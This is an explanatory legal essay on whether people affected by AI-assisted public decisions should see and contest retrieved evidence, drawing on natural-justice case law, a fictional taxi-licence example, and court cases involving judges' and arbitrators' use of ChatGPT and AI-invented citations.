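# Should AI decision systems let affected people contest retrieved evidence before deciding?

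## The duty to disclose and the systems it would bind

Natural justice is the common-law name for the minimum fair procedure that courts and public officials owe people before deciding against them. It has two parts. The rule against bias keeps people from judging cases in which they have a stake. The hearing rule entitles people to know the case against them and to answer it. The duty to disclose comes from the hearing rule. It requires deciders who obtain adverse material that the affected person has not seen to show it to that person and hear the reply before deciding. Judges developed this duty for officials who read letters, memos and reports. Public bodies have begun to use AI systems that search for documents themselves and then decide, or draft a decision for someone to sign. This raises the question of whether people should see what those systems find in time to answer it.

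In a fictional case, Paul Harris has driven a taxi for eleven years and applies to his city council to renew his licence. The licensing officer uses an AI system that searches the council's files and the web and then drafts a decision. It finds a 2019 newspaper report about a taxi driver named Paul Harris who was convicted of assaulting a passenger. The draft recommends refusal because the applicant is not a fit and proper person to hold a licence, and the officer signs it. The convicted man is a different Paul Harris, who is twelve years older and lives two hundred miles away. The applicant could have proved this with a passport and an old electricity bill, but nobody showed him the article. He learns of it on appeal, after weeks without income.

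The mistake was linking the newspaper article to the applicant, and only he could have spotted it at a glance. The article was accurate, the search found what the query described, and the draft summarised the article correctly.

### What the hearing rule requires

A passage in an internal memo was decisive in the leading Australian case. Mr and Mrs Kioa, who came from Tonga, stayed in Australia after their temporary permits expired, and the authorities arrested Mr Kioa in 1983. An immigration department officer then recommended deportation in a submission to the minister's delegate, who held the power to deport. *Administrative law mythbuster no 02*, by the law firm Clayton Utz, reprints the damaging sentence, which concerned Mr Kioa's "active involvement with other persons who are seeking to circumvent Australia's immigration laws". The delegate accepted the recommendation without the Kioas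 having a chance to answer the allegation.

In *Kioa v West* (1985), Australia's highest court held by four to one that this was a breach of procedural fairness, the term Australian judges now tend to use for natural justice. The four judges in the majority reasoned differently, as Barnett (2007) explains in *Dobbing-In and the High Court*. Justice Mason stressed that the department's statement of reasons did not disavow the allegation, and that the allegation was so prejudicial that Mr Kioa should have had a chance to reply. Justice Brennan set out the test that later courts quoted. Under it, a decider need not invite comment on every piece of adverse information, but ordinarily, when confidentiality is not at stake, must let the person answer any that is "credible, relevant and significant" to the decision. Justice Brennan added that a decider cannot avoid this duty by trying to put such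 information out of mind, because it may prejudice the decision unconsciously.

The article about the other Paul Harris easily meets this test. An established newspaper's court report is credible, a conviction is relevant to fitness to drive the public, and an assault on a passenger would probably decide the outcome. Credible evidence need not be true, since the purpose of hearing the reply is to find out whether it is.

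Twenty years later, the High Court of Australia showed how low the threshold is in *Applicant VEAL of 2002 v Minister for Immigration* (2005). An Eritrean couple had asked a tribunal to review the refusal of their protection visas. Meanwhile, the immigration department received a letter alleging that the husband had admitted being accused of killing a political figure in Eritrea and that he worked for the Eritrean government. The tribunal had the letter but did not tell the couple about it. It ruled against them, saying in its reasons that it gave the letter no weight. The High Court unanimously held that this was unfair. The tribunal could withhold the letter itself and the writer's name, because separate rules govern confidential information, but it had to tell the applicant the substance of the allegations, even though it could have refused the visa on other grounds.

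Barnett draws two lessons from the ruling that carry over well to software. First, courts now establish what the decider had to do during the hearing and then compare that with what the decider did, rather than starting from the written reasons. Second, the duty to disclose no longer depends on Justice Brennan's second idea, the risk of unconscious prejudice. The decider must disclose material to the affected person unless it is evidently not credible, not relevant or not significant, and nobody has to establish how it affected the decider's thinking. This makes the duty much easier to apply to a language model, because a draft that never mentions the newspaper article is in much the same position as the tribunal's reasons. The article was in the input, but it is hard to say whether it tilted the recommendation, and on this approach Harris would not have to prove that it did.

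An older case, the Privy Council's *B. Surinder Singh Kanda v. The Government of the Federation of Malaya* (1962), reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In Malaya in 1957, a prosecution over forged lottery tickets collapsed because witnesses, including police officers, had given plainly false evidence. A Board of Inquiry concluded that Inspector Kanda was the "villain of the piece". The police commissioner then appointed another officer to hear disciplinary charges against Kanda, and that officer read the Board's report before the hearing. Kanda did not get a copy until the fourth day of the lawsuit he brought after his dismissal. The Malayan courts had disagreed about whether the report was likely to have biased the officer, but Lord Denning considered that the wrong question. He held that a right to be heard, if it is worth anything, includes a right to know what evidence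 people have given and what statements they have made, and then to have "a fair opportunity to correct or contradict them". A court will not ask whether the undisclosed material did harm, because the "risk of it is enough".

Kanda also won on the ground that the commissioner had no power to dismiss him. The Privy Council therefore left open whether the unfair hearing would by itself have made the dismissal void, so the case is firmer authority on what a fair hearing requires than on the consequences of an unfair one. The judges saw nothing wrong in giving the officer the witnesses' statements, since he would read those out in Kanda's presence. They objected to his receiving the report, in which the Board had weighed the witnesses' evidence, drawn on its own inquiries and judged Kanda's character. When an AI system condenses a file into a paragraph for an official, that paragraph is more like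 the report than the statements.

In a formal hearing, a US federal agency must decide on the record, which consists of the transcript, the exhibits and the papers the parties filed. The main exception is official notice, which lets an adjudicator accept a fact as true without requiring anyone to prove it. When a decision rests on official notice of a material fact from outside the record, the Administrative Procedure Act (5 U.S.C. § 556(e)) entitles a party who asks in time to a chance "to show the contrary".

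*Independent Research by Agency Adjudicators in the Internet Age* (2019) is the closest thing to official guidance for a decider with a search engine. It is a recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, and it concerns human adjudicators who look things up online. It advises agencies to publish lists of suitable sources, to tell adjudicators how to judge whether a web page is authentic, to specify when internet material must go into the record and how to preserve it in a stable form, and to give the parties access to sources that the agency's own website does not carry. On official notice, it recommends rules that let a party rebut a fact, rebut an inference from the fact, or add to the fact and explain it. Harris would need to rebut the inference, because the conviction happened but he is not the man the court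 convicted. The recommendation is only advice, and the statute covers formal hearings before federal agencies, so it would not apply to a city taxi licence.

The American rule, section 556(e), applies when a decision *rests on* an outside fact, while the Australian duty applies when the material is of a certain quality, whatever the decider did with it. This difference matters more for machines than it ever did for people. A council can easily list the passages its software gave a model, but showing which of them the answer rested on takes experiments, because a model can cite a passage that played no part in its answer. A council could follow a rule on the Australian pattern using the list alone. The drawback is that people would receive documents that had no influence on the result, and if a system opened two hundred pages, the one that mattered could be hard to find.

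### Accuracy and respect

Barnett sorts the reasons for procedural fairness into instrumental and non-instrumental ones. The instrumental reason is accuracy, since the affected person often has information the decider lacks, and a decider who hears it will make fewer mistakes. Disclosure can also save time by focusing everyone on the points in dispute. The non-instrumental reason is respect for the person. People should know why an authority is treating them as it does and be able to take part in the decision, and they find an unfavourable result easier to accept when they have taken part. Lord Denning had this second reason in mind when he observed that no losing party will feel fairly treated after learning that the other side had access to the judge.

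Barnett also records the objections to the duty. Attention to procedure can distract from whether the decision itself was just. The duty is so flexible that officials cannot easily predict what it requires. Complying takes time and money, and some of the material it brings in is irrelevant. These objections are serious for an agency with a hundred thousand cases a year, and American courts weigh the burden of a procedure against the errors it would prevent.

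The two reasons for disclosure, accuracy and respect, usually apply together, but AI can weaken one without weakening the other. Suppose the council buys software that matches names to dates of birth, and mistakes of identity almost disappear. Accuracy becomes a weaker reason for disclosure, but respect does not, because a correctly identified driver may still have something to say, such as that an appeal court quashed the conviction or that it dates from when he was nineteen. Now suppose instead that the council sends every applicant the retrieved documents and invites comments, but the comments never alter a draft. Disclosure then does nothing for accuracy, and it is hard to see how it shows applicants respect.

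*Kioa v West* suggests that courts would not need new doctrine to apply the duty to the most common AI arrangement, in which software drafts and an official signs. The officer who wrote the sentence about Mr Kioa only advised the delegate, who adopted the advice, and the duty attached to the exercise of the power. Justice Mason called procedural fairness a "flexible obligation", and Clayton Utz advises officials to assume that it applies to every decision affecting a person's rights, interests or legitimate expectations unless a statute clearly provides otherwise. The renewal of a licence after eleven years is a plain example. The delegate in *Kioa* could read the whole submission, but an official with an AI draft may not know what material the system used.

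The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Principles to guide the safe use of AI in courts and tribunals* includes the principle that people should keep the right to "assess and challenge" what an AI system produces, and that courts and tribunals should notify anyone whose rights are significantly affected when AI makes or materially influences a decision. The proposal covers the courts and tribunals of one Australian state, but not licensing offices.

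*AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a justice of the UK Supreme Court to government lawyers, cites a 2024 National Audit Office survey in which 70% of UK government bodies were piloting or planning to use AI. Sales explains that such systems can be opaque because a public body conceals how they work to protect intellectual property, because the people reviewing them cannot read code, or because the process is too complex for anyone to follow. This opacity is a much greater obstacle to explaining a decision than to disclosing a document. The council could have sent Harris the newspaper article, which is in ordinary English, without explaining the model. Sales also notes that engineers can program automated systems to leave a good audit trail, which is a better record than most officials keep of what they read.

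### How a retrieval system answers

A language model on its own writes from parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets it also draw on a collection of documents. Before any application arrives, engineers gather the documents, cut them into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, and run each passage through a model that converts it into a vector, a long list of numbers. This model is trained to give passages with similar meanings vectors that lie close together. The vectors and their passages make up the index. Many systems also keep an ordinary keyword index, because vectors are imprecise for matching names and numbers.

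Harris's application then goes through five steps.

1. The system turns the task into a query, such as "Paul Harris taxi driver conviction complaint".
2. It searches. The software converts the query into a vector *q* and compares it with the vector *p* of each passage, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them: cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖). The result is 1 when the two point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. The system keeps the best fifty, say.
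3. It ranks. A slower and more careful model reads the query together with each of the fifty passages and scores them again. Five or ten survive.
4. Software pastes the survivors into the language model's input, each with a label, alongside the instructions and the application form.
5. The model writes the draft, a word or piece of a word at a time, and inserts the labels as citations.

The scores in the second and third steps measure how well a passage fits the query, not whether it is about the applicant. A report of a taxi driver called Paul Harris assaulting a passenger fits almost perfectly, so it ranks at the top. Splitting documents into passages can make this problem worse. The article may give the convicted man's age and home town in its opening paragraph and the court's sentence in the sixth. If the search returns only the later passage, the model never receives the details that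 would have shown he is not the applicant.

An agent works in a loop. Its developers give the model a task and tools such as a web search, a page reader, the council's database and a calculator. The model writes a request for a tool, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes another request or answers. A basic RAG system searches once, in a way its engineers fixed beforehand, whereas an agent may search forty times, with each result shaping the next search.

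This could help or hurt Harris. An agent might look up the convicted driver's age, compare it with the application form and discard the article. Or it might read the article, search for "Paul Harris assault trial", find four more reports of the same trial, and draft a refusal citing five sources about the wrong man. An official who checked the citations would find that they all agreed. On long runs, many agents also replace earlier results with their own short notes because the model's input has a size limit, so the original article may no longer be there when the model writes its answer.

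### Where new material enters

Harris supplied a form, a medical certificate and his driving record. He has not seen any other material the model receives, unless it is something he already knows.

Some of the evidence is in the index before the driver applies. The council may have loaded ten years of passengers' complaints, including complaints that staff dismissed without ever telling him. Gaps in the index matter as much. If it contains a newspaper article but not the paper's later correction, no query will retrieve the correction.

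Live search results are less stable because rankings shift from day to day and newspapers amend and delete pages. ACUS warned in 2019 that the impermanence of web publication could affect the record a reviewing court relies on. A council that keeps only the link may send Harris to a page that no longer contains what the system retrieved.

Tools can produce facts that did not exist before the case began. For example, an identity-checking service returns "92% match", a program translates a foreign police certificate, or a script adds up penalty points. A bare number is almost impossible to contest. To challenge the match, Harris would need to know which records the service compared and which details matched.

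Parametric knowledge is harder to disclose because there is no document to hand over. The name Paul Harris may have appeared in the model's training data, or the model may have absorbed a generalisation about how often violent offenders reoffend. Either could affect the draft without appearing in any log of searches. If the model wrote the claim out, the council could disclose it but not where it came from. Justice Brennan's test presupposes information that someone holds and could hand over, so the analogy with a human official's file no longer holds here. A better comparison may be with an official's general experience, which no one has ever had to disclose item by item.

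The duty would not cover everything on these routes. ACUS excludes traditional legal materials from its definition of independent research, so retrieving the licensing regulations would not trigger the duty. Asylum tribunals have also long treated general information about a country differently from allegations about a person. The central case is an adverse document about the applicant personally that the system retrieved and the applicant has never seen.

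Whether a duty to disclose would have done Harris any good comes down to three questions.

Did the decider show the affected person the retrieved article, or at least its substance? This is possible only if someone can say what the system retrieved and used.

An affected person's reply to the evidence has to arrive while the decision is still open. Clayton Utz advises officials to begin the process as early as possible and to set the time for reply according to the person's circumstances. A system that retrieves, ranks and drafts within a minute leaves no time to reply unless its designers build it in.

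Officials must give submissions "proper, genuine and realistic consideration", in Clayton Utz's words. When a human official decides, a court can only infer from the reasons whether that happened. With software, anyone with access to the system can test more directly whether a valid answer changed the outcome, by running the case once with Harris's passport in the input and once without it, then comparing the drafts.

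## Rulings built on AI material the parties never saw

Since 2024, several courts have considered accusations that judges and arbitrators decided cases using material from an AI tool without first showing it to the parties. These judges and arbitrators were lawyers working on their own, not officials with a search system, but their cases are among the closest to Paul Harris's situation.

### The lifespan of a solar panel

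A Dutch homeowner sued his neighbour over a roof extension, which he said had made his solar panels 77% less productive. The parties had not supplied enough information for the judge to work out the exact loss. flib.nl's *Judge uses ChatGPT*, a law firm's note on the case, explains that Article 6:97 of the Dutch Civil Code allows an estimate in that situation. So the judge consulted ChatGPT after the hearing, while writing the judgment. The Gelderland District Court's ruling of 7 June 2024 put the average life of a panel from 2009 at 25 to 30 years, "partly on the basis of ChatGPT", and settled on 27.5, according to the translation in DutchNews.nl's *Dutch judge uses ChatGPT to help reach a verdict* (2024). The judge also used ChatGPT for the average price of electricity and for a finding that damaged insulation could not be reused.

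Some experts say that panels last up to forty years, DutchNews.nl reported. A 2009 panel with a life of 27.5 years had about twelve years left when the court gave judgment, while one with a life of forty years had nearly twenty-five. If the yearly loss stayed the same, using forty years instead of 27.5 would roughly double the compensation for future years. The owner could have called an expert who favoured the forty-year figure, and the neighbour could have replied that these panels were already wearing out.

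CMS's *Netherlands lower court use of GenAI in a ruling sparks controversy*, a law firm commentary, explains that a Dutch court may not base a decision against a party on evidence that the party has had no opportunity to comment on, even when the court is only estimating damages. In 2011 the Dutch Supreme Court applied this rule to a judge's own internet search. A financial guardian had bought an administration system with the protected person's money. The Court of Appeal ordered the guardian to refund the price because information it had found online suggested that the system mainly served the guardian's own administration. The Supreme Court held that the guardian should have had a chance to respond to that information.

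The rule has an exception for facts of common knowledge, so a judge need not ask the parties whether Amsterdam is the capital of the Netherlands. The drafters of the legislation defined such facts as those that every normally developed person knows "or can know from sources accessible to everyone". That definition was workable when accessible sources were few, but now that anyone can look up almost anything in seconds, a literal reading would leave very little of the rule. The Supreme Court had already rejected part of that reading in 2008, when it held that information does not become common knowledge merely because it appeared in a newspaper. On that reasoning, a council could not justify its failure to mention the article on the other Paul Harris by pointing out that anyone could have read it.

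CMS prefers the test that Dutch criminal courts use. Under that test, a fact is common knowledge if it requires no specialist knowledge and cannot reasonably be disputed, regardless of how the judge learned it. The lifespan of a solar panel clearly fails this test because specialists dispute it.

It is less clear whether showing the parties ChatGPT's answer would have cured the problem. Van Duin and Rietveld (2025), in *Generatieve AI en de civiele rechter*, reject the comparison with a judge who uses a search engine. The court in the 2011 case had found information that it could have passed on. ChatGPT could not search the web at the time of the Gelderland judgment, so its answer came from what it had learned in training and there was no original source to check. They think there is little point in asking parties to comment on such an answer, especially if the parties are not told which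 model version and prompt the judge used. According to flib.nl, most lawyers would treat the two situations alike and let the parties respond.

Van Duin and Rietveld are right that the parties could not have challenged the origin of the 27.5 years, but they probably dismiss the value of a reply too quickly. The parties could still have challenged the figure itself, with evidence such as a manufacturer's warranty or an engineer's report. Disclosure is less useful when nobody can trace a claim, but it still helps. CMS suggests the better practice of using the chatbot only to find sources, checking them, and sending the parties anything reasonably open to dispute. This has become easier now that chatbots search the web and link to what they find.

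A court spokesman told the press that ChatGPT had been only one of several sources and had not determined the result. The Australian tribunal in *Applicant VEAL* made a similar argument about the letter it had received, and lost. The argument might be stronger under the Dutch rule, which concerns the evidence on which a court *bases* its decision. But it is hard to sustain in this case because the judge had named ChatGPT as part of the basis for the figure.

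### Roblox, Sony and the Chinese market

The Gelderland judge disclosed using ChatGPT, but in an American dispute a year later, the losing party had to infer its use from the text of the decision.

John LaPaglia, a consumer from Connecticut, brought an arbitration claim against Valve, which runs the online games store Steam. In arbitration, the parties agree to have a private arbitrator settle their dispute with a binding ruling, called an award. LaPaglia argued that Valve had monopolised the market and he had overpaid for his games. The arbitrator, Michael Saydah, heard his claim and those of 22 other people over ten days in December 2024. The last brief arrived on 23 December, and Saydah issued a 29-page award in Valve's favour on 7 January. In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, LaPaglia (2025) asked a federal court in California to set the award aside, partly on the ground that Saydah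 had outsourced his role to AI.

The petition cites three statements from the award. Saydah wrote that platforms such as Roblox were innovating with "more mature content like horror elements paying off", that Sony and Microsoft had partnered "just last year" to explore cloud gaming, and that there was major competition from China. He gave no source for these statements, and according to LaPaglia nobody had put them in evidence or argued them. The statements were about competition in the games industry, and the central dispute was whether Valve had monopoly power.

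The parties could have quickly improved these statements if they had seen them. Sony and Microsoft announced a partnership of that kind in May 2019, more than five years before the award. "Last year" might have come from an old news report in a model's training data, or from a person's imperfect memory. LaPaglia's correction was also questionable. He told the court that Roblox is a children's game with no horror elements, but Roblox is a platform where users publish their own games, and horror games such as *Doors* are popular there. A tribunal needs to hear from both sides before it relies on a fact like this.

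LaPaglia's evidence that AI wrote the award was weak. Saydah had told the parties during a break that he had used ChatGPT to write an article for an aviation club, and that he wanted to finish the case before a trip to the Galapagos. A law clerk then asked ChatGPT whether the Roblox paragraph looked machine-written, and the response was yes. Valve replied that this was the only purported evidence, and added that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's arbitration lawyer for submitting citations fabricated with AI. It also pointed out that the petition's quotation from an 1853 Virginia case does not appear in that case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* traces the quotation to an old editor's note, which an AI legal research company had reproduced on its website.

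In December 2025, Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro dismissed the case because it did not involve more than $75,000, the threshold for a federal court to hear a dispute of this type between citizens of different states. The judge did not say whether Saydah had used AI or whether it would have mattered.

LaPaglia made his case harder by arguing that the arbitrator had delegated his job to AI, because he then had to prove that AI had written the award. A complaint about disclosure would not have needed that proof, since the remark about Roblox came from outside the record whether Saydah took it from ChatGPT or somewhere else. The Federal Arbitration Act lets courts set aside awards for misbehaviour that prejudices a party's rights. This might have covered undisclosed facts, but nobody made that argument to the court.

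### Authorities that did not exist

On 22 April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award over its AI-generated reasoning in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*. This is the first publicly reported annulment of an award on that ground.

Osman, which provides residential care for adults in Montreal, claimed about $1.2 million from the public health authority for 2019 to 2022. The national agreement covering its contracts allowed 90 days to give written notice of a dispute, but Osman's trade association gave notice nearly three years after the authority refused to pay. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, heard half a day of argument in July 2025 and a month later dismissed the claim as too late. Osman and the association had argued that the time limit was unlawful because Quebec's Civil Code forbids changing limitation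 periods by contract.

In rejecting that argument, Jeanniot cited an article by the legal scholar Frédéric Bachand, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award involving a hospital. Nobody could find the article. The court decisions did not exist, and their reference numbers led to unrelated cases. Quebec's legal information service, SOQUIJ, confirmed that the arbitral award did not exist either. A real decision with a similar number concerned a 30-day limit in the Labour Code, whereas Jeanniot had cited the supposed award for a limit set by contract. He cited no other authority for his reasoning, and any real cases were in the summaries of the parties' arguments.

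A Quebec court may not review the merits of an award, and even an error of law is no ground for annulment. The applicants therefore had to show a fault in the procedure, not just that the legal reasoning had no basis. They had originally claimed a breach of their right to be heard, but they withdrew that ground during the hearing. They continued to argue that Jeanniot had not followed the arbitration procedure, because he had delegated part of his decision to an AI tool.

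Justice Martin Sheehan accepted this. The parties had chosen Jeanniot from an agreed list of ten arbitrators and were entitled to his decision. Writing the reasons is part of deciding, because decision makers often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, so that the award reflects only their own opinion. They may use research assistants, clerks, and even reliable AI tools, as long as they remain responsible for the drafting.

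The court annulled the award because Jeanniot had delegated his authority. It did not hold that he should have shown the parties his legal sources before relying on them. Justice Sheehan did quote the maxim "he who decides must hear" as a corollary of the right to be heard, because the parties have not really been heard unless the person who heard them also decides. The law firm Gowling WLG therefore describes the ruling as rooted in that right, which is a fair description of where the principle comes from.

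The two faults, delegation and non-disclosure, can occur separately. An arbitrator who has a model write an entire award, using only documents that both sides have seen, has delegated the writing but has nothing to disclose. Another arbitrator might use a model to find a damaging newspaper report about one party, read it carefully and, without disclosing it, personally write a well-reasoned award that relies on it. That arbitrator has delegated nothing, but the party is in the same position as the couple in *Kioa v West*.

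Public bodies are more likely to commit the second fault. The health authority had cited Federal Court rulings on Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that Canadian immigration officers use to view applicants' files. The applicants in those cases lost because the evidence showed that an officer had made the decision. Justice Sheehan distinguished the rulings for that reason, and noted that the immigration department said Chinook does not use AI. A council whose licensing officer reads and signs each draft would probably also argue that an officer made the decision. That argument does not answer the complaint that Harris never saw the article, though it may answer a complaint about who decided.

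Consent can also defeat an objection to delegation. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) recalls writing the first draft of an arbitral award in South Africa as a trainee in 1999. The losing company was furious when it found out, but the Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the parties had agreed that the arbitrator's assistant would do substantive work. An arbitrator might seek the same protection by announcing at the outset that AI will help with the drafting. The parties would then know that AI was being used, but not what material it had supplied. For the same reason, a notice on the council's website about its use of AI would not have helped Harris.

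Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone would detect reliance on AI without glaring signs such as hallucinations. In Montreal, the health authority objected that there was no expert evidence of AI involvement, but Justice Sheehan applied the ordinary civil standard, the balance of probabilities, and held that the invented cases were sufficient proof in themselves. A system that retrieves real documents and cites them properly would leave no such evidence. Delegation will become harder to prove as these tools improve, and the parties may still not know what the tool found.

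### Would anyone have noticed in time?

The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center, a non-profit that promotes arbitration in technology disputes, addressed undisclosed AI material in the AI guidelines it published in April 2024. Under Guideline 7, an arbitrator must not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without first making appropriate disclosures to the parties and, as far as practical, letting them comment on it. If an AI tool cannot cite independently verifiable sources, the arbitrator also must not assume that the sources exist or that the tool has described them accurately.

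The first part would have covered the remarks in LaPaglia's award if they came from AI. The second part fits Montreal almost exactly. But the guidelines bind nobody unless the parties or the tribunal adopt them, and they depend on arbitrators disclosing where their information came from. The first part also has a gap for AI summaries of the record. If a model condenses a 2,000-page transcript and misstates a witness's testimony, an arbitrator could argue that there was nothing to disclose because the transcript was already in the record.

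If Jeanniot had followed Guideline 7 and sent the parties his list of authorities two weeks before issuing the award, they would almost certainly have found the problem. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* notes that checking a legal citation on a standard database takes only minutes, and the losing side's lawyers had a strong reason to do it. They did find the invented cases after the award, with the evidence already described. The real decision would have taken longer to check, because someone had to read it to see that its time limit came from a statute. An arbitrator who knows that both sides' lawyers will check every reference will also probably check them first.

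A more recent South African case supports this. Moyo (2026), in *AI hallucinations strike again at SA courts*, reports that in July 2026 a Labour Court judge halted a disciplinary hearing against three municipal employees until the court had reviewed two rulings made during the hearing. The judge found preliminary evidence that the person chairing the hearing may have relied on authorities invented by AI in both rulings. Because the hearing was still in progress, the employees could challenge the rulings before anyone decided whether to discipline them.

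In July 2025, lawyers for the state of Mississippi pointed out errors in an order by Henry Wingate, a federal judge, within days of receiving it. Wingate later told a Senate inquiry that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity in drafting the order. On 22 October 2026, in the same case, an appeals court lifted Wingate's injunction against a state law restricting diversity programmes and sent the case to a different judge. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that Wingate's orders had also contained fabricated quotations and cited a nonexistent case.

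These readers all knew the case or had lawyers, and usually both. An applicant for a taxi licence could say at once that he is not the man in a newspaper article, but he could not easily tell whether a decision called *Tremblay v. Commission scolaire de la Jonquière* exists. Lawyers can expose invented law more easily than most other people can, but the person concerned is often better able than a lawyer to spot false facts about himself.

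Existing law does not always require deciders to disclose their legal research, and the ACUS advice leaves it out too. That is reasonable when the sources are public statutes and judgments that lawyers are expected to know, but not when a judgment is invented. Saying that the Quebec Court of Appeal decided something in 2005 is then a false statement of fact, which the parties could not have known about beforehand. A sensible duty to disclose would cover any authority that a model supplied and the decider has not opened and read.

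Disclosure can also work against the person who receives it. Under section 73 of the English Arbitration Act 1996, parties who take part in proceedings without objecting lose the right to object later, unless reasonable diligence would not have revealed the problem. Mayer Brown expects this to apply to parties who fail to check their opponents' citations. The firm makes an exception for false authorities that first appear in the award, since nobody could have objected to those earlier. But if the tribunal circulates them beforehand, the exception seems not to apply, and a party that did not check them might lose the right to object. This is tolerable between two law firms, but it would be harsh if a council sent an applicant two hundred retrieved pages and later treated silence as agreement.

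### The defence that it made no difference

Decision-makers who fail to show someone a document often argue that the result would have been the same anyway. The legal issue is materiality, or whether a procedural fault could have changed the outcome.

Courts differ on how much harm they require. Lord Denning, in Inspector Kanda's case, thought the risk of harm was enough. In Quebec, the court first asks whether there was a significant violation of the agreed procedure. A formal irregularity that caused no prejudice and could not have had "the slightest effect" on the outcome does not count. If the violation was significant, the court weighs its nature, whether it undermines the integrity of the proceedings, and how far it affected the award. In England, someone who challenges an award for this kind of irregularity must show that the tribunal might well have reached a different conclusion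 without it. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* adds that some courts applying the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing awards abroad, require proof that the outcome *would* have been different.

Harris could satisfy even the strictest of these with his passport. The Montreal case is much less clear-cut, because the arbitrator may have reached a lawful result. Justice Sheehan relied on a real Court of Appeal decision from 2012, *Construction Infrabec v. Paul Savard*, to reject the argument about the Civil Code. That court had enforced a clause giving a contractor 120 days to notify a claim, and held that the clause did not conflict with the Code. If someone had exposed the invented cases before the award, the health authority could have cited *Infrabec* instead, and Jeanniot might still have dismissed the claim.

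Jeanniot's own account also supports this. According to Mayer Brown, he told a trade publication that he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, without meaning to change the substance. He said he had not checked what it gave him. If that is true, the invented cases had no part in his conclusion, because he had already reached it. The admission is also awkward, because the award presented those cases as its legal support.

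Justice Sheehan nevertheless found that the fault had probably affected the outcome significantly. He reasoned that the invented decisions were central to the award, so a party could reasonably believe that more careful checking would have led the arbitrator to reconsider. This is rather thin, because a party's reasonable belief does not show that the arbitrator was likely to reconsider. He might have made more of a point raised in argument, that an arbitrator in another dispute had reached a different conclusion on the same issue, which suggests that the answer was open. A court that is barred from reviewing the merits is also badly placed to predict what a better-informed arbitrator would have decided.

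The classic reply to this defence comes from the English judge Robert Megarry in *John v Rees* (1970), a case about a split in a local Labour Party in Wales. Megarry imagined people asking why a tedious hearing is needed when the result is obvious from the start. He answered that the law is full of "open and shut cases which, somehow, were not", and of charges that looked unanswerable until somebody answered them. He added that people resent a decision against them when they have had no chance to influence it.

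The first part of his answer concerns the limits of a decider's confidence, since an official who has read only one side finds the case obvious partly because the other side is missing. The licensing officer would surely have called Harris's case open and shut. His remark about resentment is the argument from respect, which holds even if the reply would have changed nothing.

Megarry didn't estimate how often obvious cases turn out otherwise, and an agency with a hundred thousand files would want to know. If one reply in five changes the result, hearings are clearly worth holding, but if it is one in fifty thousand, the argument for them rests mostly on respect. Megarry's answer is strongest before the decision, when "it would make no difference" is a prediction by the person whose judgment is in question. Years later, a court may know what the missing reply would have said, and sending a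 hopeless case back for another hearing helps almost no one.

English law has since moved towards the defence at that later stage. Since 2015, a court reviewing a public body's decision has had to refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome for the applicant would not have been substantially different, unless there is an exceptional public interest in granting one. In Quebec, Justice Sheehan noted that a reasonable decision might similarly survive a procedural breach on an appeal or in judicial review, where courts do look at the substance, but he did not have to decide the point. Most people who complain about a council or a ministry would use one of those routes, so his ruling gives them less protection than it might appear to.

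A public body with an AI system could try to prove the defence by experiment. It could delete the newspaper article from the input, run the case again and show that the draft still recommends refusal. This would be decent evidence that the article had not affected the draft, but it would not show what effect the applicant's answer might have had. A driver who learned that the council had read about an old assault might have sent in a reference from his employer that also addressed the council's other concerns. That reference would not be in the file, because nobody had asked him for it.

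## Asylum decisions and retrieved country information

Paul Harris lost his licence because of a newspaper article about one man, but asylum officials mostly look up facts about whole countries, such as whether the police protect religious minorities or which militia controls a province. They need these facts because refugee law protects people whose fear of persecution is well founded, and an applicant's own story rarely settles whether it is. Legal systems differ on whether officials must show applicants this material before relying on it. AI tools now help officials in Britain find it.

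### The Home Office's two tools

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, publishes notes on conditions in countries that asylum applicants come from. Caseworkers can use its chat tool, Asylum Policy Search, to ask questions such as whether gay men face violence in a particular country. The tool finds the relevant parts of the notes and summarises them. A separate tool, Asylum Case Summarisation, summarises the transcript of the applicant's interview, which can exceed 50 pages. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that both tools use GPT-4o. OpenAI released that model in May 2024, and it is far behind the best models of late 2026. Open Rights Group campaigns for digital rights and wants the Home Office to suspend both tools.

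Policy search works much like the RAG systems described earlier. The summariser doesn't retrieve documents, because the caseworker already has the transcript, but it can still produce new material. If the applicant described two arrests and the summary mentions only one, the caseworker has read an account that differs from the applicant's and that the applicant has not seen.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots that ran between May and December 2024. In the first pilot of the summariser, 60 caseworkers used the tool for eight weeks and 15 worked without it. A second round had 45 caseworkers with the tool and 15 without. They logged 334 cases with the summariser and 95 without it. In the policy search pilot, 50 caseworkers logged 270 cases with the tool, and 30 logged 214 without it. Staff with summaries reviewed transcripts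 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. Policy search saved 37 minutes a case, 12 before the interview and 25 while the caseworker wrote the decision.

The savings are plausible, even though staff reported these times themselves and the Home Office chose offices that were available rather than representative. The evidence that neither tool affected decision quality is much weaker, because specialists read every interview summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went through the ordinary process. The pilot therefore tested the effect of giving caseworkers summaries that an expert had already approved.

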